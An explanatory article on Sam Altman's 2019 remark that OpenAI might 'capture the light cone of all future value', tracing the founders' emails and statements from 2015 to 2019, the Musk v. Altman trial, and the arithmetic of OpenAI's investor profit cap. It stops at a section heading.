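# Early OpenAI remarks that AGI could capture the light cone of all future value

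## What Altman said in May 2019 and how it has been quoted

In May 2019 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a live audience that his company might one day "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". He presented this as a problem of ownership, saying that no one group of investors should have so much. Six years later, when OpenAI moved to lift the limit on what its investors could earn, critics cited the remark as evidence of how much value its leaders had once thought it might capture.

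*Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes the remark most fully. Speaking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the technology that OpenAI exists to build, Altman said, "The problem with AGI specifically is that if we're successful, and we tried ..."

### The setting

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that aimed to make advanced AI benefit everyone. Donors gave it $130.5 million, but by 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions for computing power and staff. That March they created OpenAI LP, a company in which outsiders could invest. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Each investor could earn profits up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. This arrangement was two months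 old when Altman spoke in May.

His interviewer was Connie Loizos, editor-in-chief of the venture capital publication StrictlyVC. In a report on AI companies' business models for the AI Now Institute, Brian Merchant describes another part of the conversation in which Altman made the light cone remark. Loizos called OpenAI "amorphous" and asked how it would work as a business. Altman replied that it had never made any revenue and had no plans to, beyond a "soft promise" to its new investors that the finished machine would find a way to earn them a return. The audience laughed.

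### AGI, light cones and contests with one winner

OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system meets this definition by doing paid work better than people do, regardless of how it works or whether it understands anything. Employers now pay people to do most of this work. If one firm owned the only machine that did it better, and could run it cheaply, much of that money might go to the firm. How much the firm could keep would depend on rivals, prices, taxes and law, which Altman did not mention in the remark.

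The light cone is a concept from the theory of relativity. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event here can affect a distant place only after light has had time to get there. In the simplest case, an event at distance *d* from us and a time *t* from now lies within our future light cone when *d* ≤ *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so nothing done on Earth today can affect it for the next four years. On a graph with two dimensions of space laid flat and time running upward, the boundary is a cone that widens upward from the here and now. The formula needs correcting in an expanding universe, because the most distant galaxies recede too fast for any signal from us to reach them.

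People who write about the far future use the term more loosely, to mean everything our civilisation could ever affect, and that sense fits Altman's sentence. Taken strictly, his phrase is muddled, because a light cone is a region of space and time. Value does not have one, and ours does not cover the whole universe. He could have said, more precisely, "all the value that anyone could ever create in the part of the universe we can reach", but a live interview does not call for that much care, and the audience almost certainly understood the general idea.

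A contest is winner-take-all when the first or best competitor gets nearly the whole prize. For example, when two laboratories race to patent the same invention, the team that files second may get nothing even if its work is just as good. Altman's remark is close to this idea, though he did not use the term, because a company that captured all future value would leave none for its rivals.

### What the wording commits him to

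Altman opened with "the problem", which presented the capture of all this value as something to guard against. The word "specifically" narrows the complaint to AGI. He was worried that this one product might yield profits of a different order, and nothing in the remark suggests that he had come to think badly of profit in general. He had been president of Y Combinator, a startup incubator, where his job was to help founders and their backers get rich.

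The condition "if we're successful" is ambiguous because OpenAI could succeed in two ways. It could build AGI itself, or, according to its Charter, it could fulfil its mission by helping others to bring about an AGI that benefits everyone. In the second case OpenAI would have little to capture, since someone else would own the AGI. Altman must therefore have meant the first, though he did not say that OpenAI would build AGI, or when.

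The next three words, "and we tried", most naturally add a further condition. If OpenAI succeeded, and if it then tried to capture the value, maybe it could. The past tense is hypothetical, as in "if we tried, we could". On this reading, capture requires a decision. A company could build AGI and choose not to capture the value, for example by giving the technology away, charging little for it or handing the proceeds to others. "And we tried" could also be an aside about the effort of building AGI, in which case it adds almost nothing. The commas aren't evidence for either reading, since a transcriber added them. The first reading seems better, though, because the words lead straight into "maybe we could", where "could" refers to capturing the value.

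Altman hedged twice in "Maybe we could." He said the outcome was possible but gave no probability, so a writer who cites the sentence to show that he expected OpenAI to own the future is claiming too much. The worry still deserves attention even if the outcome is unlikely. *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), points out that when a good is astronomically large, even a 1% chance of it can be worth an astronomical amount. The same reasoning applies to ownership, so a clause in an investment contract that matters in only one future out of a hundred is worth arguing over if that future holds nearly all the value.

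In business, to "capture" value means to keep it. A firm that invents something useful captures only part of the value it creates, and the rest goes to customers, rivals and the public. Many technologists believe that AGI would create immense wealth, but Altman made the stronger claim that OpenAI might keep it. "All" is probably an exaggeration for "an overwhelming share", since customers who got no value from a product would have no reason to buy it.

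Altman said "maybe" about whether this could happen, but in the second sentence he said "for sure" about whether one group of investors should have the value. That moral judgement is quite narrow. It rules out one kind of owner, but he did not say that OpenAI should leave the value uncaptured or who should hold it instead. His words are compatible with ownership by a nonprofit, a government, the world's population or, read literally, several groups of investors. He was also talking about who owns the value, which is separate from who decides what an AGI does. A person could favour strict limits on investors' profits while keeping a great deal of power over the technology for himself.

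### How the quotation has travelled

Hedley and colleagues cite a YouTube video by Loizos, *Sam Altman in Conversation with StrictlyVC*, which they date to 18 May 2019, and place the quotation at 45:34. Their caption directly beneath the quotation reads "Sam Altman, 2020", but that year must be wrong because the video was posted in 2019. Merchant also places the event in the spring of 2019, though the conversation may have taken place some days before the video's date. The error is small, but anyone who relies on the caption alone will place the remark at a time when the capped-profit company was no longer new, and will miss that Altman was speaking about an arrangement he had only just made.

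The letter's signatories, who included former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates, asked the two attorneys general to stop a restructuring that would have taken control of OpenAI away from the nonprofit. They opened a passage on what OpenAI means by AGI with the light cone remark. Alongside it they quoted other statements about money: "unprecedented economic benefits", from a 2018 congressional hearing, and "close to infinite wealth", from a 2022 podcast interview with Altman. These quotations support their argument, since control of a company matters more if the company might own more. But a quick reader could mistake remarks made over four years, to quite different audiences, for a single position that OpenAI's leaders held throughout.

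A shorter version appeared that October, on the day the attorneys general conditionally accepted a revised plan. In *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, published in his newsletter Obsolete, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely quoted some of Altman's words and paraphrased others. The two versions differ as follows.

| Wording in *Not for Private Gain* | Lovely's wording in Obsolete |
|---|---|
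| "The problem with AGI specifically" | No equivalent |
| "if we're successful" | "if OpenAI succeeded at building AGI" |
| "and we tried" | No equivalent |
| "maybe we could" | "might" |
| "capture the light cone of all future value" | Same words |
| "for sure not okay for one group of investors" | Same words |

Lovely's version preserves more of Altman's meaning than a quick comparison suggests. His "might" expresses the same uncertainty as Altman's "maybe we could". He drops the word "problem" but keeps Altman's objection to the investors, which still conveys disapproval. His phrase "succeeded at building AGI" resolves an ambiguity, almost certainly as Altman intended.

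The most important omission is "and we tried". In the longer wording, a successful OpenAI could choose whether to attempt the capture, while the shorter one leaves open that it might simply happen without anyone choosing it. Leaving out those three words makes Altman sound much more like a believer in a winner-take-all contest, where the winner ends up with everything because it won. In the full remark, he was describing a winner that would have to try to take everything, and he was telling an audience that included people interested in investment that it would be wrong to do so for investors alone. The omission also takes some responsibility away from him, because if capture needs an attempt, the person running the company can be asked whether he means to make one.

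Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted Lovely's passage in his newsletter, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The short version of the quotation there is copied from Lovely, so it is not independent evidence of what the recording contains. Mowshowitz added, "I guess Altman is okay with that now?" The criticism is only partly fair. The restructuring removed the caps, so investors could in principle keep a far larger share of any enormous success, which is the outcome Altman had objected to. But the nonprofit received a 26% stake, so the investors' share would still fall well short of the whole.

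The two writers also differed in how seriously they took the remark. Lovely cited it to defend an estimate, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek, that would value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. He argued that if such figures were a fantasy, OpenAI had done much to create it. Mowshowitz called the same calculation "deeply silly", but agreed that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lay in futures where its profits were huge.

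### Where the idiom comes from

Altman's sentence combines investors' language about capturing value with talk of everything humanity could ever reach, which comes from a literature on the long-term future. Bostrom's 2003 paper is an early and influential example of that literature. It opens with suns that light empty rooms and with "our great common endowment of negentropy" running down. Negentropy is roughly the capacity of matter and energy to do something useful before they decay into disorder. To estimate the loss, Bostrom assumes that our local supercluster of galaxies holds 10¹³ stars, that an advanced civilisation could draw 10⁴² computer operations a second from each, and that simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. On these figures, 10³⁸ minds could run at once, so about that many human lives are lost for every century that colonisation is delayed.

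Value in this calculation means lives worth living, not money. If Altman was using the word in the same sense, his remark is much stranger than a worry about excess profits, because a company that captured this kind of value would have a say in who lives in the future and how well. If he meant value as a venture capitalist does, the light cone only indicates how much money he had in mind. His reference to investors suggests the financial sense, though the size of the image suggests the other, and he may not have had a sharp distinction in mind.

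Altman's remark resembles Bostrom's ideas more than his wording. *Astronomical Waste* does not use the term "light cone"; Bostrom writes there of the "accessible region of the universe". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses "cosmic endowment" for what humanity could do with the matter and energy it could eventually reach. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an online post that reproduces two pages of the book, includes his estimate that at least 10⁵⁸ human lives are at stake if there are no alien civilisations. The book also has a counterpart to Altman's single owner, which Bostrom calls a "singleton". *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, describes the singleton as an actor with no internal conflicts and no opponents, and summarises the abilities it would need to take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton need not be a company and has no shareholders,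 but the idea also involves one party coming to possess nearly everything.

Altman knew of *Superintelligence* four years before the interview. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a post on his own blog, Altman (2015) recommended the book as "the best thing I've seen on this topic". But there is no evidence that he took the phrase from Bostrom. Light cones are standard in introductions to relativity, and the expression is common among people who discuss the far future online; two of the readers who commented on the reproduced pages of *Superintelligence* use it without explaining it. Altman could have picked it up from a conversation, a physics book or somebody else's blog.

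Altman may have kept using the phrase, and in its astronomical sense. When OpenAI hired Fidji Simo to run its business in 2025, Amir Efrati of The Information reported in *Altman On Dyson Spheres, Colonizing the 'Light Cone'* that Altman had discussed colonising the light cone with people at OpenAI. The evidence is thin, because Efrati relies on one unnamed person who had heard Altman discuss it, and the date of the conversation is unknown. If the account is accurate, Altman thought of the light cone as a place that people might settle with the help of the machines OpenAI was trying to build.

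## What OpenAI's founders said from 2015 to 2019 about who would gain from AGI

In 2019, Altman objected to investors capturing all the value AGI might create. When he and Musk planned the laboratory by email in 2015, it had no investors, and both men were worried about Google. In the years between, the founders often discussed who should control AGI, but much less often who would get rich from it.

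Most of the evidence for the founders' private views became public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024. The emails and diary entries date from the time and were not written for publication, so they are better evidence than their writers' testimony years later. But the two sides chose many of the extracts to help their own case.

### 2015: getting there before Google

Altman first wrote publicly about the subject in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In the sequel, he urged governments to regulate the field and argued that much would depend on the first such machine (both posts are in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*). He thought being first mattered because of what the machine might do to people, and profit was barely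 part of his argument.

Altman was more direct in private. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that in that case "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

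Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that required when it was unclear: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

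Altman called a distributed future the safest kind, but he proposed to reach it by putting one well-meaning organisation ahead of the others and letting five men from the technology industry decide the hard cases. He was more careful about money. Researchers would have "significant financial upside", but he wanted this to be unrelated to what they built, so he proposed paying them partly in Y Combinator equity. He expected this to remove some of the conflict of interest. Four years before the light cone remark, Altman had therefore already seen that people with a financial stake in AGI might make worse decisions about it.

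### From the founding announcement to the elected board

Before the launch, the founders tried different ways of describing what they feared. In November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's future chief technology officer, told Musk that he wanted people to talk about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". On 8 December Musk drafted an opening paragraph in which the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated". An hour later Altman sent back a version in which AI would not be "concentrated in the hands of the few".

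Neither phrase appeared in the announcement of 11 December, in which OpenAI (2015) called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and gave its aim as "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Both drafts had named a danger as well as a hope here, but the published text expresses only the hope. OpenAI's page has also since lost the word "safely", which had allowed for the possibility that some AI would be too dangerous to distribute. The copy that Conn (2015) posted that day on the Future of Life Institute's website, in *OpenAI Announced*, has "as is possible safely".

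Altman and Musk spoke of the danger again that month in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes the main passages. Altman wanted AI to be free to everyone, rather than "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He said OpenAI could aim for this because it had no shareholders to enrich, unlike "a for-profit company, like a Google". When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would, but that everyone would be able to use it. He added that if someone used an AI to do harm, many others would be there to contain it.

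Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, thought this reasoning failed whether AI developed quickly or slowly. If AI went from crude to superhuman within weeks, which he called a "hard takeoff", publishing the research would help the most careless team, since it could skip the safety tests and finish first. If progress was slow, a company that dominated AI would face the same pressures Microsoft once had, from competitors and from a government able to break it up. Alexander could not tell which future the founders had in mind, or whether they expected one company to have the technology or several. His complaint was fair, since "not a single entity" was only a preference and Altman had given Levy little reason to think that a single entity was likely.

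Someone whose name is redacted in the released copy sent Alexander's post to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied on 2 January 2016. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they came closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit "from the fruits of AI after its built", and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered, "Yup." Weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

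In Sutskever's version, the laboratory keeps the science and shares only the benefits, so it receives those benefits first and everyone else depends on its decision to pass them on. If it published everything instead, other people could use the technology themselves and keep what they earned from it. Who owns the laboratory therefore matters much more when it keeps the science, and Altman's remark about investors makes sense only in that case.

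Musk was preoccupied with DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This was Musk's description of a rival, and nothing from DeepMind in the emails supports it. In April, after a New York Times researcher asked for a comment on AI, he wrote to his aide that nobody should let "any one company or person" control its power. He added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

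The public message stayed close to this. In March 2016, while preparing answers for a magazine's fact checker, Brockman wrote that the benefits of OpenAI's research should go to the world "rather than any one institution". Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's annual filings and found that in those for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI promised to spread AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible. In a New Yorker profile of October 2016, Altman told Tad Friend that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a governing board. This plan would have involved far more people than the five men in his June 2015 email, but OpenAI has never held such an election.

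### 2017: a quarrel about one man's control

By the summer of 2017 the founders believed they would need far more money than donors were likely to give. In an email to Musk and Brockman on 12 July, which OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever discussed what he called the business of building AGI. He thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. He wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the designs of the chip company Cerebras. He wrote that with enough funding they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

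Sutskever evidently believed that whoever reached AGI first could shape what followed. He did not estimate what AGI would earn or say who would receive it. Brockman did not assume that a company would own AGI in the end. On 21 July he told Musk that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit business in AI research and hardware in 2018, and later become a government project, with question marks in place of a date.

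The founders then negotiated over the for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Brockman that Musk seemed fixed on holding 50% to 60% of the equity. Musk wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He had in mind a board of about twelve, or sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He expected to have a quarter of the influence on a board of that size.

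Sutskever and Brockman did not trust the later part. On 20 September they emailed Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. But they said the proposed structure gave Musk himself a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

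Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI. They answered that he had behaved otherwise in the negotiation, for example by insisting on being chief executive while saying that he hated the job. He had also told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed. They argued that once the company was clearly on its way to AGI, it would matter more than any individual, and a threat to resign would no longer restrain him. So even if he meant no harm, they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which he could become a dictator if he "chose to", when they could design one that ruled this out.

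Altman's 2019 remark is similar. On the more natural reading of "and we tried", he too was describing something OpenAI could choose to do, and he too thought it should settle the matter in advance. But he was worried about profit, while they were worried about control, which a limit on investors' returns would have left with Musk.

Sutskever and Brockman also discussed money elsewhere in the email. They did not want to buy Cerebras through Tesla, Musk's car company, because Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' returns conflicted with OpenAI's mission. This is the closest private forerunner of Altman's objection to investors. The two admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years guide them, and that they had not pressed Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough. They wrote that success on the scale they were discussing had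 seemed so "hubristic" that they had not seriously considered what it would imply. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* noticed that OpenAI's version of the email and the court exhibit differ by a word in a sentence about a non-solicitation agreement, but the passage on dictatorship is the same in both. Musk replied to the email nine minutes after receiving it, saying that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until its founders committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He also argued publicly for that structure in 2017, saying that a nonprofit need not make decisions for the benefit of shareholders.

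Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, convinced that Google was winning. On 31 January he had warned that without dramatic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance", and at the end of 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to Google and DeepMind, on its current course, at 0%. No other founder came as close to predicting a single winner. Musk had a reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to persuade the others either to expand OpenAI enormously or to build AGI at Tesla.

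Brockman's answer to the January warning was calmer. He thought that OpenAI could still expand and that its mission would increasingly be a "superpower" as AGI came nearer. But he didn't want to risk the world in a close race, writing, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He also reported that the possible backers he had talked to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He still wanted OpenAI to do its best to remain a nonprofit.

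### 2018 and 2019: the founders begin to talk about wealth

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It also said that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, a phrase similar to one in Brockman's January email. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. The Charter sets no limit on profits because OpenAI had no investors then.

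The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI thus agreed to give up first place, and whatever wealth came with it, to a competitor it approved of. It made no such promise about others, and the term "value-aligned" leaves it plenty of room to decide which projects qualify. OpenAI must have expected more than one serious project near the end, and it feared that these projects would cut corners on safety as they raced.

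A few months later, Brockman told a congressional hearing that AGI could bring "unprecedented economic benefits" to society at large. In March 2019, when OpenAI opened itself to investors, he and Sutskever wrote that if it succeeded, they expected it to generate far more value than it would owe its investors and staff. That spring, Brockman said that a company that built AGI would create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company".

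The most valuable companies in the world were then worth about $1 trillion each. "Orders of magnitude" in the plural means a factor of at least a hundred, so Brockman, taken literally, was talking about $100 trillion or more, which exceeds what the whole world produced in 2019. But he was speaking of the value that the company would create. Altman went further in May by speaking of capturing value, and his image of the light cone implied an even larger amount.

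### What Musk v. Altman added

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He later accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, and much of his case relied on a journal Brockman kept in 2017.

In a court filing, Musk's lawyers quoted an entry of 6 November in which Brockman recorded the conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". He meant a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits to a public purpose. They also quoted him as writing that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and "pretty morally bankrupt" to do so.

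OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer extracts in reply. These include notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk discussed moving from a nonprofit to "B-corp or C-corp or something". They also show that Sutskever's preference for a company was not firm, since he said on 6 November that he could be happy in the nonprofit world. The longer extracts are good evidence against any suggestion that Musk had wanted OpenAI to have no for-profit arm. Brockman's remark about stealing the nonprofit, however, means much the same in the longer version. OpenAI says that he and Sutskever were considering a demand from Musk that they commit to the nonprofit, and felt it would be deceptive to accept and later create a company without his approval. By its account, they turned him down because they feared that accepting would leave them stuck in a structure that could not raise enough money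 while Musk pursued AGI at Tesla.

In another entry, from 2017, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), the lawyer Steven Molo questioned him about the line on 4 May 2026, after Brockman had disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Molo asked why he had not donated most of it to the nonprofit. Brockman also testified that he had never invested his own money (Newsday, 2026). With OpenAI valued at $852 billion, his stake was about 3.5% of the company.

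The entry is good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich while he was telling colleagues that OpenAI's duty was to humanity, but weak evidence that he expected OpenAI to capture all future value. The founder of a very successful startup might hope to make a billion dollars, and that is tiny compared with the sums he was discussing in public by 2019. He may have thought that AGI would be worth vastly more and that his own share would be small. Or he may not have connected his own wealth with the value of AGI, which would fit his admission that September that he and Sutskever had not thought seriously about success.

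Some of the best-known details come only from later recollections. In posts from 2024 and 2026, OpenAI says Musk told his co-founders that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. Neither statement appears in the emails and notes printed with these claims, and OpenAI published the posts while defending itself against Musk. Musk has told an interviewer that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously. Musk's emails from the time show that he was afraid of Google and DeepMind, but they don't establish what Page said to him. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman remembered many dinners about AI in 2015, several of them with Musk, and thought people had made too much of one.

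On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue. Fortune (2026) reported that they therefore did not rule on the merits of his complaint, so the trial did not settle whether the founders had betrayed their original purpose. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, or whether Musk's own attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

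### Did they expect one winner or fear one?

The table lists the main statements by audience and subject.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Public or private | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Altman | Readers of his blog | Public | Safety, being first |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman | Musk | Private | Being first |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman | Musk | Private | Being first, power |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI | General public | Public | Sharing benefits |
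| December 2015 | Altman and Musk | Steven Levy | Public | Power |
| February 2016 | Musk | Brockman | Private | Being first, power |
| October 2016 | Altman | The New Yorker | Public | Power |
| 2017 | Altman | General public | Public | Wealth (shareholders) |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Musk and Brockman | Private | Being first |
| September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman | Musk and Altman | Private | Power |
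| 2017 | Brockman | His own journal | Private | Personal wealth |
| January 2018 | Musk | Co-founders | Private | Being first |
| April 2018 | OpenAI | General public | Public | Power, being first |
| 2018 | Brockman | Congress | Public | Wealth (society's) |
| Spring 2019 | Brockman | General public | Public | Wealth (the company's) |

Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman all feared that AGI would have a single winner. They said so to one another as well as to the press, so the fear was probably sincere. It was also convenient, since each of them tended to see the danger in somebody else. Musk worried about Hassabis. Sutskever and Brockman worried about Hassabis and then Musk, and in 2015 Altman worried about Google.

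It is less clear whether the founders expected a single winner. Musk came close to expecting one in 2018, when he thought Google would make everyone else irrelevant. But Altman told Levy that many AIs keeping one another in check was a far more likely outcome than a single overwhelming machine. The Charter provides for several projects running close together. On this evidence, most of the founders thought a single winner was possible, though not inevitable, and would be terrible if it were the wrong one.

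The founders were less consistent about whether OpenAI itself should be first to build AGI. In 2015 Altman planned to build the first general AI, and in 2017 Sutskever wanted an overwhelming advantage in hardware. But Not For Private Gain quotes Brockman as saying of AGI that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The Charter commits OpenAI both to staying at the cutting edge and to standing aside for a suitable rival. In private, the founders talked far more about how to get ahead than about when to stand aside.

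Only Altman seems to have used the light cone phrase. It does not appear in the emails from 2015 and 2016, the emails OpenAI published in 2024, or the 2026 journal extracts. Musk came closest to its scale when he described a board that might decide "the fate of the world", but he was working out how many votes he would need on it.

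## The remark as a reason to limit what investors could earn

By the time Altman spoke in May 2019, OpenAI had investors and had just limited what they could earn. The simplest reading of his remark is that he was explaining why. If a company might one day own a large part of all future wealth, it should settle who gets the money while that prospect is still remote, because investors will accept a limit more readily when they doubt they will ever reach it.

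### How the remark fits the announcement of March 2019

OpenAI (2019) had announced the profit cap on 11 March. In that post, Brockman and Sutskever predicted that the company would create far more value than it would owe its investors and staff. Nearly all of that value would therefore go to the nonprofit. They wanted "most of the value (monetary or otherwise)" to benefit everyone, and they called the cap an important first step.

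Altman's remark follows the same reasoning. His image was far grander than anything in the post, but a listener who knew about the cap on investors' returns would have understood that he was defending it.

The height of the cap also supports this reading. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money, which very few investments return. A cap that high would never affect an ordinary successful company, so it made little sense unless OpenAI's leaders thought the company might become far more valuable than that. They described the multiple as "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and expected to offer lower ones in later rounds. By 2021, according to Altman, the caps for new investors were in single digits.

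OpenAI also tried to keep investors' money from influencing its decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on payouts to investors and staff. Every investor signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

Altman was still defending the cap in 2023, in plainer terms than his 2019 remark. *Not for Private Gain* quotes his 2023 comment that OpenAI had needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much". In May of that year he told a Senate subcommittee that binding legal commitments capped the profits of investors and employees, and that the nonprofit kept "all residual value for the benefit of humanity".

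The cap redirected any excess returns to a charity, but it did not reduce the amount that OpenAI might capture. In March 2019 the charity's board had eight members, three of them OpenAI employees. The cap met Altman's objection to investors, but it would not have reassured anyone who disliked the idea of one owner having so much wealth.

### The arithmetic of the cap

A host of Chicago Booth's podcast *Capitalisn't* gave the example of an investor who put in $10 million and, under a cap of 100 times the investment, could receive at most $1 billion. She laughed as she said "at most". If that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have been $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit.

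The same reasoning applies to the whole company. Let *V* be the total value that OpenAI eventually has to distribute, and let *K* be the sum of the capped claims that investors and staff hold on it. OpenAI pays those claims first, so the nonprofit gets *V* − *K*, or nothing if *V* is below *K*.

Now suppose that the nonprofit gives up this arrangement for an ordinary 26% shareholding, which is what it received in 2025. It then gets 0.26*V*, however large or small *V* turns out to be. The cap is better for the nonprofit when

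*V* − *K* > 0.26*V*, which means that *V* > *K*/0.74, or about 1.35*K*.

Below that point the shares are better. The table shows what happens when *K* is $1 trillion.

| Total value *V* | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% | Investors and staff under the cap | Investors and staff with 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion | $500 billion | $370 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion | $1 trillion | $999 billion |
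| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion | $1 trillion | $74 trillion |

Compared with a cap on investors' returns, holding shares leaves the nonprofit $130 billion better off if OpenAI is worth $500 billion, but $73 trillion worse off if it is worth $100 trillion. That $73 trillion goes to investors and staff instead.

If $500 billion and $100 trillion were the only possibilities, the cap would give the nonprofit more on average whenever the chance of $100 trillion was above about 0.18%. Altman's "maybe" was therefore reason enough for a cap. But this calculation counts every dollar equally, and a charity's hundredth trillion would probably do less good than its first.

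The example is simpler than either real arrangement. It leaves out dilution, the fall in an owner's percentage when a company sells new shares to other people. Under the cap, new investors would have added to *K* instead. The example also treats *K* as a fixed sum, although it was not fixed. Finally, it leaves out the warrant that the nonprofit obtained in 2025, which is a right to receive more shares later.

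### How large the capped claims were

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, gave a figure for *K*. He said that under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay every capped claim (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Microsoft's share was $92 billion, about seven times its $13 billion investment. The nonprofit also had a capped claim, worth $6.08 billion, because OpenAI treated the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed as a $60.8 million investment and applied the full multiple of 100.

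The financial columnist Matt Levine had earlier estimated the old caps at about $272 billion. Mowshowitz cited this estimate in his attack on the restructuring but thought it was too low. The trial evidence suggests it was nearly right for the claims that existed in 2023.

With *K* at $275 billion, the break-even point is about $372 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion when it restructured. If OpenAI had paid out exactly that amount, the nonprofit would have received $225 billion above the caps and about $6 billion from its own claim, compared with $130 billion from a 26% shareholding. By this rough calculation, the nonprofit gave up about $100 billion even if OpenAI never grew again.

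The true loss at that valuation was probably smaller, for two reasons. Investors who joined after the 2023 agreement would have had claims of their own. Also, from 2025 the agreement raised investors' targets by 20% a year until OpenAI had paid them. One such increase would have raised *K* to $330 billion and cut the nonprofit's total to roughly $175 billion.

Over a longer period, these increases would have changed the comparison. If OpenAI paid investors nothing for fifteen years, *K* would grow to about $4.2 trillion. Even if OpenAI then had $5 trillion to distribute, the nonprofit would get only about $800 billion under the cap, compared with $1.3 trillion if it held 26% of the shares. Schizer rightly complained that the increases would come out of the nonprofit's residual. But this also weakens the critics' case, because the increases made the cap they wanted to keep much less valuable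 to the nonprofit if OpenAI grew steadily and paid its investors late.

The increases make little difference in the future Altman described. If OpenAI had $100 trillion to distribute after fifteen years, the nonprofit would still get almost $96 trillion under the cap.

### Why OpenAI removed it

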